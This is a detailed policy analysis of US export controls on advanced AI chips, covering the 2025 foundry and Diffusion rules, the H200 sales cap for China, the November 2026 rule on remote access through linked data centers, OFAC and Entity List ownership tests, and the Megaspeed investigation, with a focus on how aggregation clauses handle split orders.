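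In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a sign that a product probably needed a license. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. It also worried that a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have the packaging company combine them into a product well above the thresholds.

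Its answer was the foundry rule of January 2025. The rule presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process belongs in the strictest category, wherever in the world it is going, unless the manufacturer can overcome the presumption. One way is for an approved or authorized company to have designed the chip. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can show that the finished package has few enough transistors:

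transistor count = sum over all dies of (transistors per square millimeter for the process × die area)

As issued, the rule set the limit at 30 billion transistors. Three dies of 12 billion transistors each are well below that limit separately, but a package containing all three has 36 billion, so the presumption stands. The rule also scheduled higher limits for packages without high-bandwidth memory: 35 billion from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

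This aggregation clause uses a shared package as its linking test. BIS chose transistor count as the measure because manufacturers can check it. The foundry knows which process it used and can establish the total with the packaging company. Performance is harder to verify, because the foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file may not make the performance clear anyway.

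A shared package is also a more stable link than a shared workload, because once the dies are sealed together, the customer can't separate them for an inspection and rejoin them afterwards. But two packages on one circuit board are counted separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways manufacturers can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

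### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, limited how many chips a buyer or country could receive. It required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk sales. It also ended the order-value exception for a group of advanced chips, because BIS wanted volume limits, certification and reporting to apply to small exports of them too.

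The new exception for small buyers was called Low Processing Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) lets one ultimate consignee receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

BIS said this was well below the quantity needed to train the most advanced models. But at 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The allowance also reset every January, so a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

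The limit covered all shipments from all exporters, through any number of intermediaries, so a buyer couldn't increase its allowance by using ten sellers the way Ratzlaf had used several banks.

The exception also appears to have counted affiliates together, although it didn't mention them by name. Section 740.29 defines the ultimate consignee as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" over the chips. If two subsidiaries of one company each ordered 1,000 H100s in the same year, all 2,000 would count against the parent's allowance, and the second subsidiary would need a license for at least part of its order. The introduction to the published rule defines the term more loosely, referring only to the entity that owns the items, but only the regulation itself binds exporters.

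Under this definition, a state that owns its country's universities might have counted as the ultimate parent of all of them, and they would have had to share about 1,700 H100s. BIS could have avoided this by treating each public institution as a separate consignee.

One provision loosened the definition by letting a chip owner with headquarters in one of 19 listed countries (the United States and 18 others, mostly allies) count its chips against the allowance of a different organisation that would operate them. This would have helped a German company that owned chips for a university in Chile to operate. But an owner that used ten independent operators could have drawn on ten allowances.

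### Certificates, notices and distributors

Exporters couldn't see what their competitors had sold, so the exception relied on the buyer to report the total. Before shipping, the exporter had to get a certificate in which the buyer stated that it hadn't received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year. The exporter sent a copy to BIS within 30 days of the export. A buyer that reached the limit had to notify BIS itself.

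The certificate had a drafting flaw. According to the introduction to the rule, the buyer also had to certify that the new order wouldn't take it over the limit, but the wording the regulation prescribes for the certificate leaves this out. A buyer that had received 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign it and then order another 1,600. The second order would still have broken the yearly limit, but the exporter would have had a true certificate on file.

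The exporter also had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is about 202 H100s. A seller could avoid this second threshold by splitting an order. Eight shipments of 200 H100s would have delivered 1,600 without advance notice. BIS would have received eight certificates, some up to a month late, and the required wording of the certificate describes the items but not their quantity.

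To track quantities, BIS would have needed the ordinary export filings. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to companies that file electronic export information, gave the exception its own code. BIS could have used the code to find every direct export under the exception and add up each buyer's purchases. Shipments between foreign countries don't normally go through the US filing system, so BIS would have depended more heavily on certificates for these.

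BIS didn't allow exports through distributors under the exception. Freight companies and other intermediaries could handle the chips on the way, but the exporter had to send them directly to the final owner. A distributor would have bought in bulk and resold in small lots, leaving the exporter with no record of how many chips each buyer had received.

The exception also didn't authorise transfers within a country. If five companies each imported 1,600 H100s and then sold them to a sixth company in the same country, the resales needed separate authorisation. A regulator could have proved an unauthorised resale from serial numbers and locations alone, without showing why the five companies had ordered separately.

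### Thirty buyers and one country's cap

The exception was one of several quantity limits in the rule. BIS also limited the total number of chips for each country, except the 19 listed countries and those under a US arms embargo, such as China. It created two kinds of "validated end users", data center companies that it approved in advance and that could receive many more chips.

| Limit | Size | What BIS added together | Period |
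|---|---|---|---|
| Low Processing Performance | 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) | All shipments under the exception to one ultimate parent | Calendar year |
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) | All licensed exports to one country | 2025 to 2027 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP, rising to 5.1 billion (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | One company's chips in one country | Installed total in each quarter |
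| Universal validated end user | 25% of its chips outside the listed countries, and 7% in any one of the others | The company with all its parents and subsidiaries, by TPP | Share of its total |

BIS could enforce the country allocation from its own records. Every license application had to include a purchase order and the total TPP, so the agency only had to add up the TPP it had already licensed. Once a country reached its allocation, BIS would refuse further applications. The allocation could double if the country's government gave the United States security assurances.

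However, shipments under the exception didn't need a license, so they apparently wouldn't have counted toward the country allocation. This is the basis for the main criticism of the exception, which is that it limited each buyer but not the number of buyers:

30 × 26.9 million = 807 million TPP

Thirty unrelated companies could therefore have imported more chips in a single year than the country's three-year allocation. Ten companies could have exceeded that allocation by using their full allowances in 2025, 2026 and 2027.

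Some of those buyers might have been separate only on paper. BIS reported that organisations in China and elsewhere persistently tried to evade the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The exception excluded any buyer whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, but a front company with a local owner of record could have signed every certificate and received its own allowance. To count ten such companies as one, BIS would have had to prove who really controlled them, and the certificate didn't require ownership documents.

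BIS had some reasons to accept the risk. Without an exception, every small laboratory that wanted a few servers would have had to wait for a license. A group of front companies would also have had to house its chips together or connect them over a network before it could train a large model, and transferring the chips to another party within the country was itself a violation. A cap on total shipments under the exception in each country would have reduced the risk further, but a small buyer's access would then have depended on how much other buyers in the country had already bought.

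The rule was stricter for the large cloud companies that could become universal validated end users. They had to count the chips of all their parents and subsidiaries and report twice a year on what was in each facility. BIS could require this because it dealt with a small number of companies that wanted its approval. Requiring the same of every university and start-up would have been hard.

BIS applied another kind of aggregation to the weaker chips that exporters could send to China after notifying the agency. Exporters had to state whether the chips would go into a cluster and, if so, the finished cluster's total TPP. They also had to list the buyer's approvals from the past 12 months. This information let officials add purchases together and decide case by case, without a fixed limit on quantity.

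### A rule that was never enforced

None of these quantity limits has an enforcement record. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the government would withdraw it.

The formal withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule took another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule counted, but that the planned rescission didn't because Commerce hadn't yet carried it out and the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

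In November 2026, BIS rescinded it in the same rule that introduced a test for linked data centers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms the rescission, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced". The low-volume exception is therefore a useful drafting example, but it provides no evidence about how many buyers would have split their orders or whether BIS would have caught them.

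### The draft exemption for fewer than 1,000 chips

Press reports in March 2026 described a draft US export rule that counted chips by installation. It would have exempted installations with fewer than 1,000 chips if software prevented the chips from being clustered.

As with the "fixed set" proposal, an inspector would only have to check that the limiter was present and working. But software is easier to alter than hardware, especially for an owner that keeps the machines in its own building.

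The exemption would also have needed to define an installation. Otherwise, a company with 1,800 chips could have put 900 in each of two buildings and claimed the exemption twice. This would have done little harm if the software prevented the two buildings from working on one model. But if it restricted only connections within a building, the company could have connected the two sets afterwards.

To apply the exemption, BIS would have needed the number of chips at each address, the owners' names, and regular proof that the software was still running, but not each owner's total across all sites.

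Counting chips instead of TPP would have made the exemption more generous as chips improved. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. A thousand of Nvidia's newer B200s, at 36,000 each, have 36 million, which is more than a buyer could have received in a year under the Diffusion Rule's exception. A limit in TPP avoids this, though the exporter has to calculate the total.

The draft did not take effect in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and had withdrawn it by mid-March. BIS had described its plan as a more streamlined replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The timing fits the draft in the press reports, but the title and short description don't show that it was the same text. When BIS replaced the Diffusion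 Rule in November, it based the new worldwide control on the computing power that data centers provide to companies from China and other restricted countries.

### The 50 percent cap on sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Since then, under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it has considered applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit with existing products in mind.

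One condition requires the applicant to show that total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If US customers have received 800,000 chips, customers in China and Macau can receive up to 400,000. The introduction to the rule refers to the amount of product shipped, while the regulation refers to total TPP since the chip went on sale in the United States. For a single model with a fixed TPP, both measures give the same ratio.

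This cap is hard to evade by splitting purchases. It counts all sales to China together, so the limit is 400,000 chips whether they go to one company or a thousand, and nobody has to trace the buyers to a common owner. Dividing a product line doesn't help either. If US customers buy 400,000 of each of two models, the limit is 200,000 for each, the same total as before. A chip made only for China, like the A800, would have no US sales and therefore a limit of zero. A chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

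The seller has most of the data for this calculation. It must give BIS the number of chips it has shipped to US customers, along with their performance, memory and interconnect specifications, and explain any changes since launch. An independent US laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory can confirm that the chips match the application, but BIS would have to examine the seller's accounts to confirm the sales totals.

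The cap depends on where customers use the chips, which the seller knows less well. If a US customer buys 10,000 chips for use in the US and later moves them abroad, the chips may still count toward the US total and allow the sale of another 5,000 to China. Chips smuggled into China through a third country don't appear in the Chinese total. BIS treats sales to Chinese companies' data centers outside China separately and still presumes it will refuse a license.

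The regulation is also unclear about sales by several exporters. Server manufacturers buy chips from Nvidia and export them inside complete machines. If one applies for a license, the 50% could refer to its own sales or to worldwide sales of that chip model. The second reading fits the wording better because the text refers to total exports, not just the applicant's. However, the manufacturer would then need figures that only Nvidia and its other customers have.

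The cap took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS can still refuse a license for other reasons, even if shipments are within the cap. The rule doesn't require BIS to publish the shipment totals it receives, so outsiders can't calculate how close a chip's shipments are to the limit.

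## The US rule of November 2026 on linked data centers

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that before November 2026, US controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but these companies could often still rent capacity in other countries. Chip imports shifted as a result. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, much higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

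The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. It restricts shipments of chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and its aggregation clause adds up computing across connected sites. The rule is an example of how a government drafts such a clause, but it is too early to tell whether the clause works. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight dated 1 December, mentions no enforcement action or amendment, and the first licensing deadline is in February 2027.

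### The trigger at 12 million TPP

New section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license when a supplier has "knowledge" that advanced chips or servers are going to a data center that is providing, or is about to provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one foreign country.

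The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed the threshold. At mid-2025 prices, 758 H100s cost about $24 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception allowed more than twice as much without a license. The comparison is loose, because the exception limited yearly imports, while the new rule limits what covered companies can use.

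Only the computing available to covered companies counts toward the threshold, so a data center with 100,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't limit how much computation a customer performs over time. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that rented 700 H100s for three years could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without reaching 12 million TPP.

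### Aggregate TPP and linked data centers

Section 772.1 of the regulations defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips or equipment in a group, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The addition is simple if a customer rents a fixed set of machines, but many cloud customers rent different amounts from hour to hour. Suppose a Chinese company normally rents 400 H100s but rents 900 for one weekend. Its peak is 14.2 million TPP and its average is far below 12 million. The word "access" suggests that the peak counts, and perhaps even capacity the customer could have used but didn't. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), companies will probably have to devise their own way of measuring the total and should document it.

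The sum covers access at one data center or across linked data centers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the definition of linked data centers covers facilities connected by physical or digital networks that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. WilmerHale quotes the condition that they operate together "as a unified whole".

The rule treats data centers as linked if they are operated jointly. Being on the same campus isn't enough to link two sites, and sites in different countries can be linked. Common ownership isn't part of the definition either, so an operator that runs three separate data centers gets three separate sums, while two operators that pool their machines could get one. Unlike one of the networking tests in the MIRI draft, the definition sets no minimum connection speed, so an inspector can't use speed to determine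 whether two sites are linked.

The law firms disagree on whether linked data centers must do all three activities in the definition or just one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster join the activities with "and", but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins them with "or". If all three are required, an operator could argue that two data centers running one training job aren't linked because neither stores copies of the other's data. If one is enough, a company that only keeps backup copies at a second site might have linked the two.

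Many operators will link their sites for ordinary reasons, and the rule counts those links too. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google intends to treat a campus of computing facilities as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect clusters in different places.

### One customer or all of them?

It is unclear whether the rule's threshold applies to the combined computing of all covered companies or to each company's computing separately. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same data center. Together they have access to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each has only 1.6 million.

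Several law firms report that the operative text refers to access for "companies", which favors a single total across companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses both "companies" and "an entity" in the preamble. Katten describes the trigger as access for one company and advises operators to track computing for each customer group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve the question, and Morrison Foerster lists the mechanics of aggregation among the main topics for public comment.

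A single total would be easier to enforce against splitting. The operator would need to know only whether each customer was a covered company, and dividing a rental among several Chinese subsidiaries wouldn't change the sum. If each company had its own total, BIS would also need a test for which customers belonged together. But a single total would burden small, unrelated customers. The company that rented the last few H100s below the threshold would leave no room for the others, so an operator might refuse Chinese customers altogether. Until BIS says which total applies, operators that want to be safe will have to use the single one.

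### 2,000 H100s at three sites

Suppose one Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s outside the United States, with 667 in each of two data centers and 666 in a third. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832, so the total is 31.7 million.

| Arrangement | Sums under section 744.24 | Above 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|
| All three sites linked | 31.7 million | Yes |
| First two linked, third separate | 21.1 million and 10.5 million | The linked pair only |
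| None linked | 10.6 million, 10.6 million and 10.5 million | No |

The rule counts linked sites together, so a company gains nothing by splitting its chips among them. It counts unlinked sites separately, so each of the three stays below the threshold, whether they share one operator or each have a different one.

However, an older control may still cover many of them. Section 744.23, which dates from 2023, requires a license for chips shipped "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now interprets this to include chips for a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing. Holland & Knight's account of this interpretation includes no minimum TPP. If each of the three data centers has only the chips that the Chinese company rents, the company is the exclusive user of all three, and the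 supplier would need a license even without a link.

The two controls together cover large rentals at shared data centers and small data centers that mostly serve one Chinese company. They don't cover a company that rents a minority share below the threshold at each of several unconnected sites. Whether this matters depends on how well the company can combine the computing capacity it rents at those sites.

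A customer might also link data centers itself, by renting from three unrelated operators and using its own software to train one model across all three sites. BIS could argue that the sites are linked, since the rule includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". The operators would answer that they share nothing, and that if a customer's internet connection were enough, almost all data centers in the world would be linked. Their argument seems better, because the definition describes facilities that work as a whole, not a customer that uses several. Even if BIS won, it would still have to show that a supplier knew about the arrangement.

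The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, according to the National Law Review, because the chips in them haven't been exported. The same company could rent all 2,000 H100s at a single site in Virginia without falling under the new control.

### What the supplier has to know

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier therefore can't ignore obvious signs and claim that nobody told it about the Chinese customers.

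The rule also requires a supplier to get enough information about how a data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. Suppose a server manufacturer wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data center in Germany. If the data center refuses to provide this information or can't, this is a "red flag", and BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a prohibited use unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before shipping.

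Under the presumption, a chip supplier that doesn't know who will use the chips has to find out, apply for a license or give up the sale, whereas a bank can leave two deposits separate if it doesn't know they are for the same person. The data center must also provide information "sufficient to verify compliance", which is broad enough to cover the links between sites, because nobody can calculate the total without knowing which sites count.

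But the presumption works only when information is missing. If a data center gives a complete, plausible but false answer, the supplier may have no red flag to resolve. The supplier must be able to produce the information for BIS, but this requirement doesn't create a central register like the one for banks' reports.

The supplier also has to look beyond the data center's own customers. In the preamble, BIS interprets access "for" a covered company to include access for another customer that trains AI models for the covered company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. So if a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client, all 15.8 million TPP could count. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by renting chips through a contractor.

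The part about providing models could apply much more widely. A French developer might train a model on 1,000 rented H100s for the general market and then sell it to many clients, including a Chinese bank. On a literal reading, the data center would be over the threshold. BIS could narrow this by counting only the computing the developer used to serve the bank, but the data center's operator would need the developer's usage records to measure it.

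### When the customers change

The supplier's duty depends on what it knows when it ships the chips, but a data center can take on a Chinese customer after that. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same operator. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips.

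This also means the linking test covers links made after the data centers start operating. In the three-site example, an operator could start with separate data centers and later install software that runs them as one. The chips and customers would stay the same, but the total counted would rise from at most 10.6 million TPP per site to 31.7 million for all three together. On BIS's reasoning, the operator would need a license before connecting the sites.

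Anyone who ships or transfers covered hardware without a license must notify the recipient of the 12 million threshold and of the need for a license if the use changes. This makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance later. BIS can also notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that specified shipments need a license. This lets the agency act on a suspicious group of unlinked sites without waiting to amend the definition, though it has to find the group first.

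Data centers that were providing a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies before the rule was published have a 90-day transition. They must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Filing an application by then isn't enough.

The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold, but note that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the license would lift. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that it's unclear what happens to a data center that applies but receives no answer in time. An operator that reads the requirement cautiously might cut off customers that BIS would have allowed it to keep.

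BIS will consider applications case by case but has not published the factors it will use. Case-by-case review is more lenient than the presumption of refusal that still applies to most direct sales of these chips to Chinese companies.

### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply if the data center provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS exempts these systems because, in its view, they don't pose the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify.

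To use the exception, the supplier must report the covered company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. These reports could give BIS some of the central record that the rest of the rule doesn't provide. But BIS can't tell from a customer list whether a company is using its H100s to rank products or to train a language model, and the same chips can switch between the two within a day.

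Mixed use also raises the question of whether chips used for recommendations count toward the total. Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 H100s for recommendations and 600 for training at the same data center. Together they come to 19 million TPP, but the training chips account for 9.5 million. Because the exception covers computing provided "only" for recommender systems, the safer reading is that all 1,200 chips count. Otherwise, a company could lower its total whenever it needed to by reclassifying chips as exempt on paper.

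Katten found a more basic conflict between the regulation and its preamble. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. The regulation should prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Authority, past rentals and cost

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to issue all of the rule. In earlier guidance, BIS said that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and critics can ask why BIS wanted it if it already had the power.

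In the preamble, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that Chinese companies already need a license to receive the chips, so they shouldn't be able to get the same computing through a data center elsewhere. This is fairly persuasive for new shipments, because BIS is licensing hardware and considering what the recipient will do with it, as is common in export controls. The argument is weaker for chips already installed, where the only new event is a rental and no hardware moves in the "transfer".

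The dispute over past rentals concerns the older section 744.23. BIS says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company itself receives the chips, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report it. The National Law Review objects that the 2023 text didn't expressly cover rented computing, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims contestable.

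BIS's May 2025 guidance also supports the critics. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement that treated supplying chips to cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If the rentals had already needed a license whenever a Chinese company was the main user, the statement would have been a natural place to say so. BIS can reply that the words "for an entity" had already been in the regulation and that a warning about one risk didn't permit everything else. Katten recommends that companies talk to a lawyer before reporting themselves.

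Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous but doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. The firm says operators may have to renegotiate contracts to learn about their customers' clients, and that they need a record of each customer's computing across all linked sites. Small Chinese rentals below the threshold don't need a license, but operators still have to check their customers to show that the total is low. Katten expects lenders to data centers to need similar information.

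The government argues that the computing could help China develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomes the rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

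## Cases of splitting through companies and governments

The US rule of November 2026 treats a data center's customer as Chinese if the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Other US rules group companies by ownership. Since 2014, the Treasury has added together the stakes that several sanctioned owners hold in a company, and the Commerce Department modelled an export control rule on this approach in 2025.

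### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US financial sanctions. When it blocks a person or company, Americans must freeze that party's property and generally can't do business with it. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends the block to any company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself isn't on any list.

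Suppose one blocked investor owns 30% of a data center company, another owns 25%, and an investor with no connection to sanctions owns the other 45%:

30% + 25% = 55%

Under its 2014 guidance, OFAC adds together the stakes of blocked investors, so two of them can cause a company to be blocked even if neither has a majority. Nobody has to show that the two know each other. OFAC had earlier declined to add such stakes together under its Russia and Ukraine sanctions, which would have left the same company free to trade. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* describes the 2014 guidance as a reversal.

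Stakes held through other companies also count, but the percentages are not simply multiplied. If a blocked investor owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of a data center company, multiplying would give the investor only a 25% share of the data center company. But the holding company is itself blocked, so its whole 50% stake counts and the data center company is blocked too. If the investor owned 49% of the holding company, neither company would be blocked, even if the holding company owned all of the data center company.

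Owners can split their holdings to stay below a fixed percentage, as with any other threshold. In the example of 30% and 25%, the second investor could sell six percentage points to an unsanctioned relative, bringing the total down to 49%. OFAC therefore advises caution with companies that blocked persons control by other means or in which they hold a large minority stake, and warns that it may list such companies later.

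OFAC has sometimes looked at control as well as ownership. According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC took several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a US trust that it considered blocked because a blocked person could direct the trust, despite owning less than half of it. OFAC has since issued guidance on sham transactions that helps explain these actions. Davis Polk finds both the actions and the guidance in tension with the 50 percent rule. Looking at control makes it harder to avoid sanctions by selling a few percentage points of ownership, but a company that has added up the percentages correctly can no longer be sure whether an entity is blocked.

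### The affiliates rule and its suspension

BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that generally can't receive US technology without a license. Until 2025, a listing covered only the organisations it named. BIS listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023, but didn't add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that some of them had helped the parent get around the restrictions in the meantime.

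The affiliates rule of September 2025 made such additions unnecessary. It applied the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which listed parties together owned 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on a list of military end users or by some of the people and companies under Treasury sanctions. It didn't cover companies in the United States.

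If an affiliate's owners were subject to different restrictions, the strictest applied to the affiliate, even if the owner subject to it held the smaller stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that an exporter that knew a listed party owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to find out or apply for a license. BIS later gave chip suppliers a similar responsibility for missing information about a data center's customers.

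The rule was in force for about six weeks, which is too short to show whether automatic coverage stops diversion. The United States suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. BIS extended the suspension on the day it was due to expire in November 2026. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again. The suspension shows that a government can trade away an aggregation clause for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

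### Ownership, control and headquarters

Each of the three tests covers companies that the others leave out. The table applies them to three companies with offices in Singapore.

| Company in Singapore | 50% ownership by listed parties | Control by a listed party | Headquarters in China, including the ultimate parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 25% | Covered, at 55% | Covered if one of them runs it | Unclear, because neither has a majority |
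| A listed Chinese company owns 40% and chooses the directors | Not covered | Covered | Depends on whether choosing the directors makes it the parent |
| An unlisted Chinese company owns 100% | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

An ownership test needs a reliable shareholder register for every company in the chain. With those registers, two officials would usually reach the same answer. A control test also depends on board seats, loans, management contracts and family relationships, so it covers more of the arrangements that matter, but an outsider can rarely prove control from one document. A headquarters test works without a list of names, which helps when a government objects to a country and not to particular companies, but it depends on where a company's headquarters really is.

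BIS uses the headquarters test for AI chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency reminded exporters that the test still applied, even though BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. FDD, a research institute in Washington, infers from the reminder in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American companies had been selling chips illegally to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. BIS also let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a license, which fits the inference but doesn't establish how many such sales took place.

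### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

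On paper, Megaspeed met that condition. But Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. These facts would have been relevant under a control test, but not under an ownership test unless Alibaba had taken over the shares.

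US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. The investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges in the statement.

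The suspicion comes largely from comparing records. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. It later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't give a number. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Even if the 50,000 chips had never been found, that alone wouldn't prove they were in China.

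Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that Commerce allowed it to send spare parts. The chips may have been sold before the ban and delivered afterwards, or the ban may have been too narrow. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that the China specialist Chris McGuire asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, a question the joint statement doesn't address.

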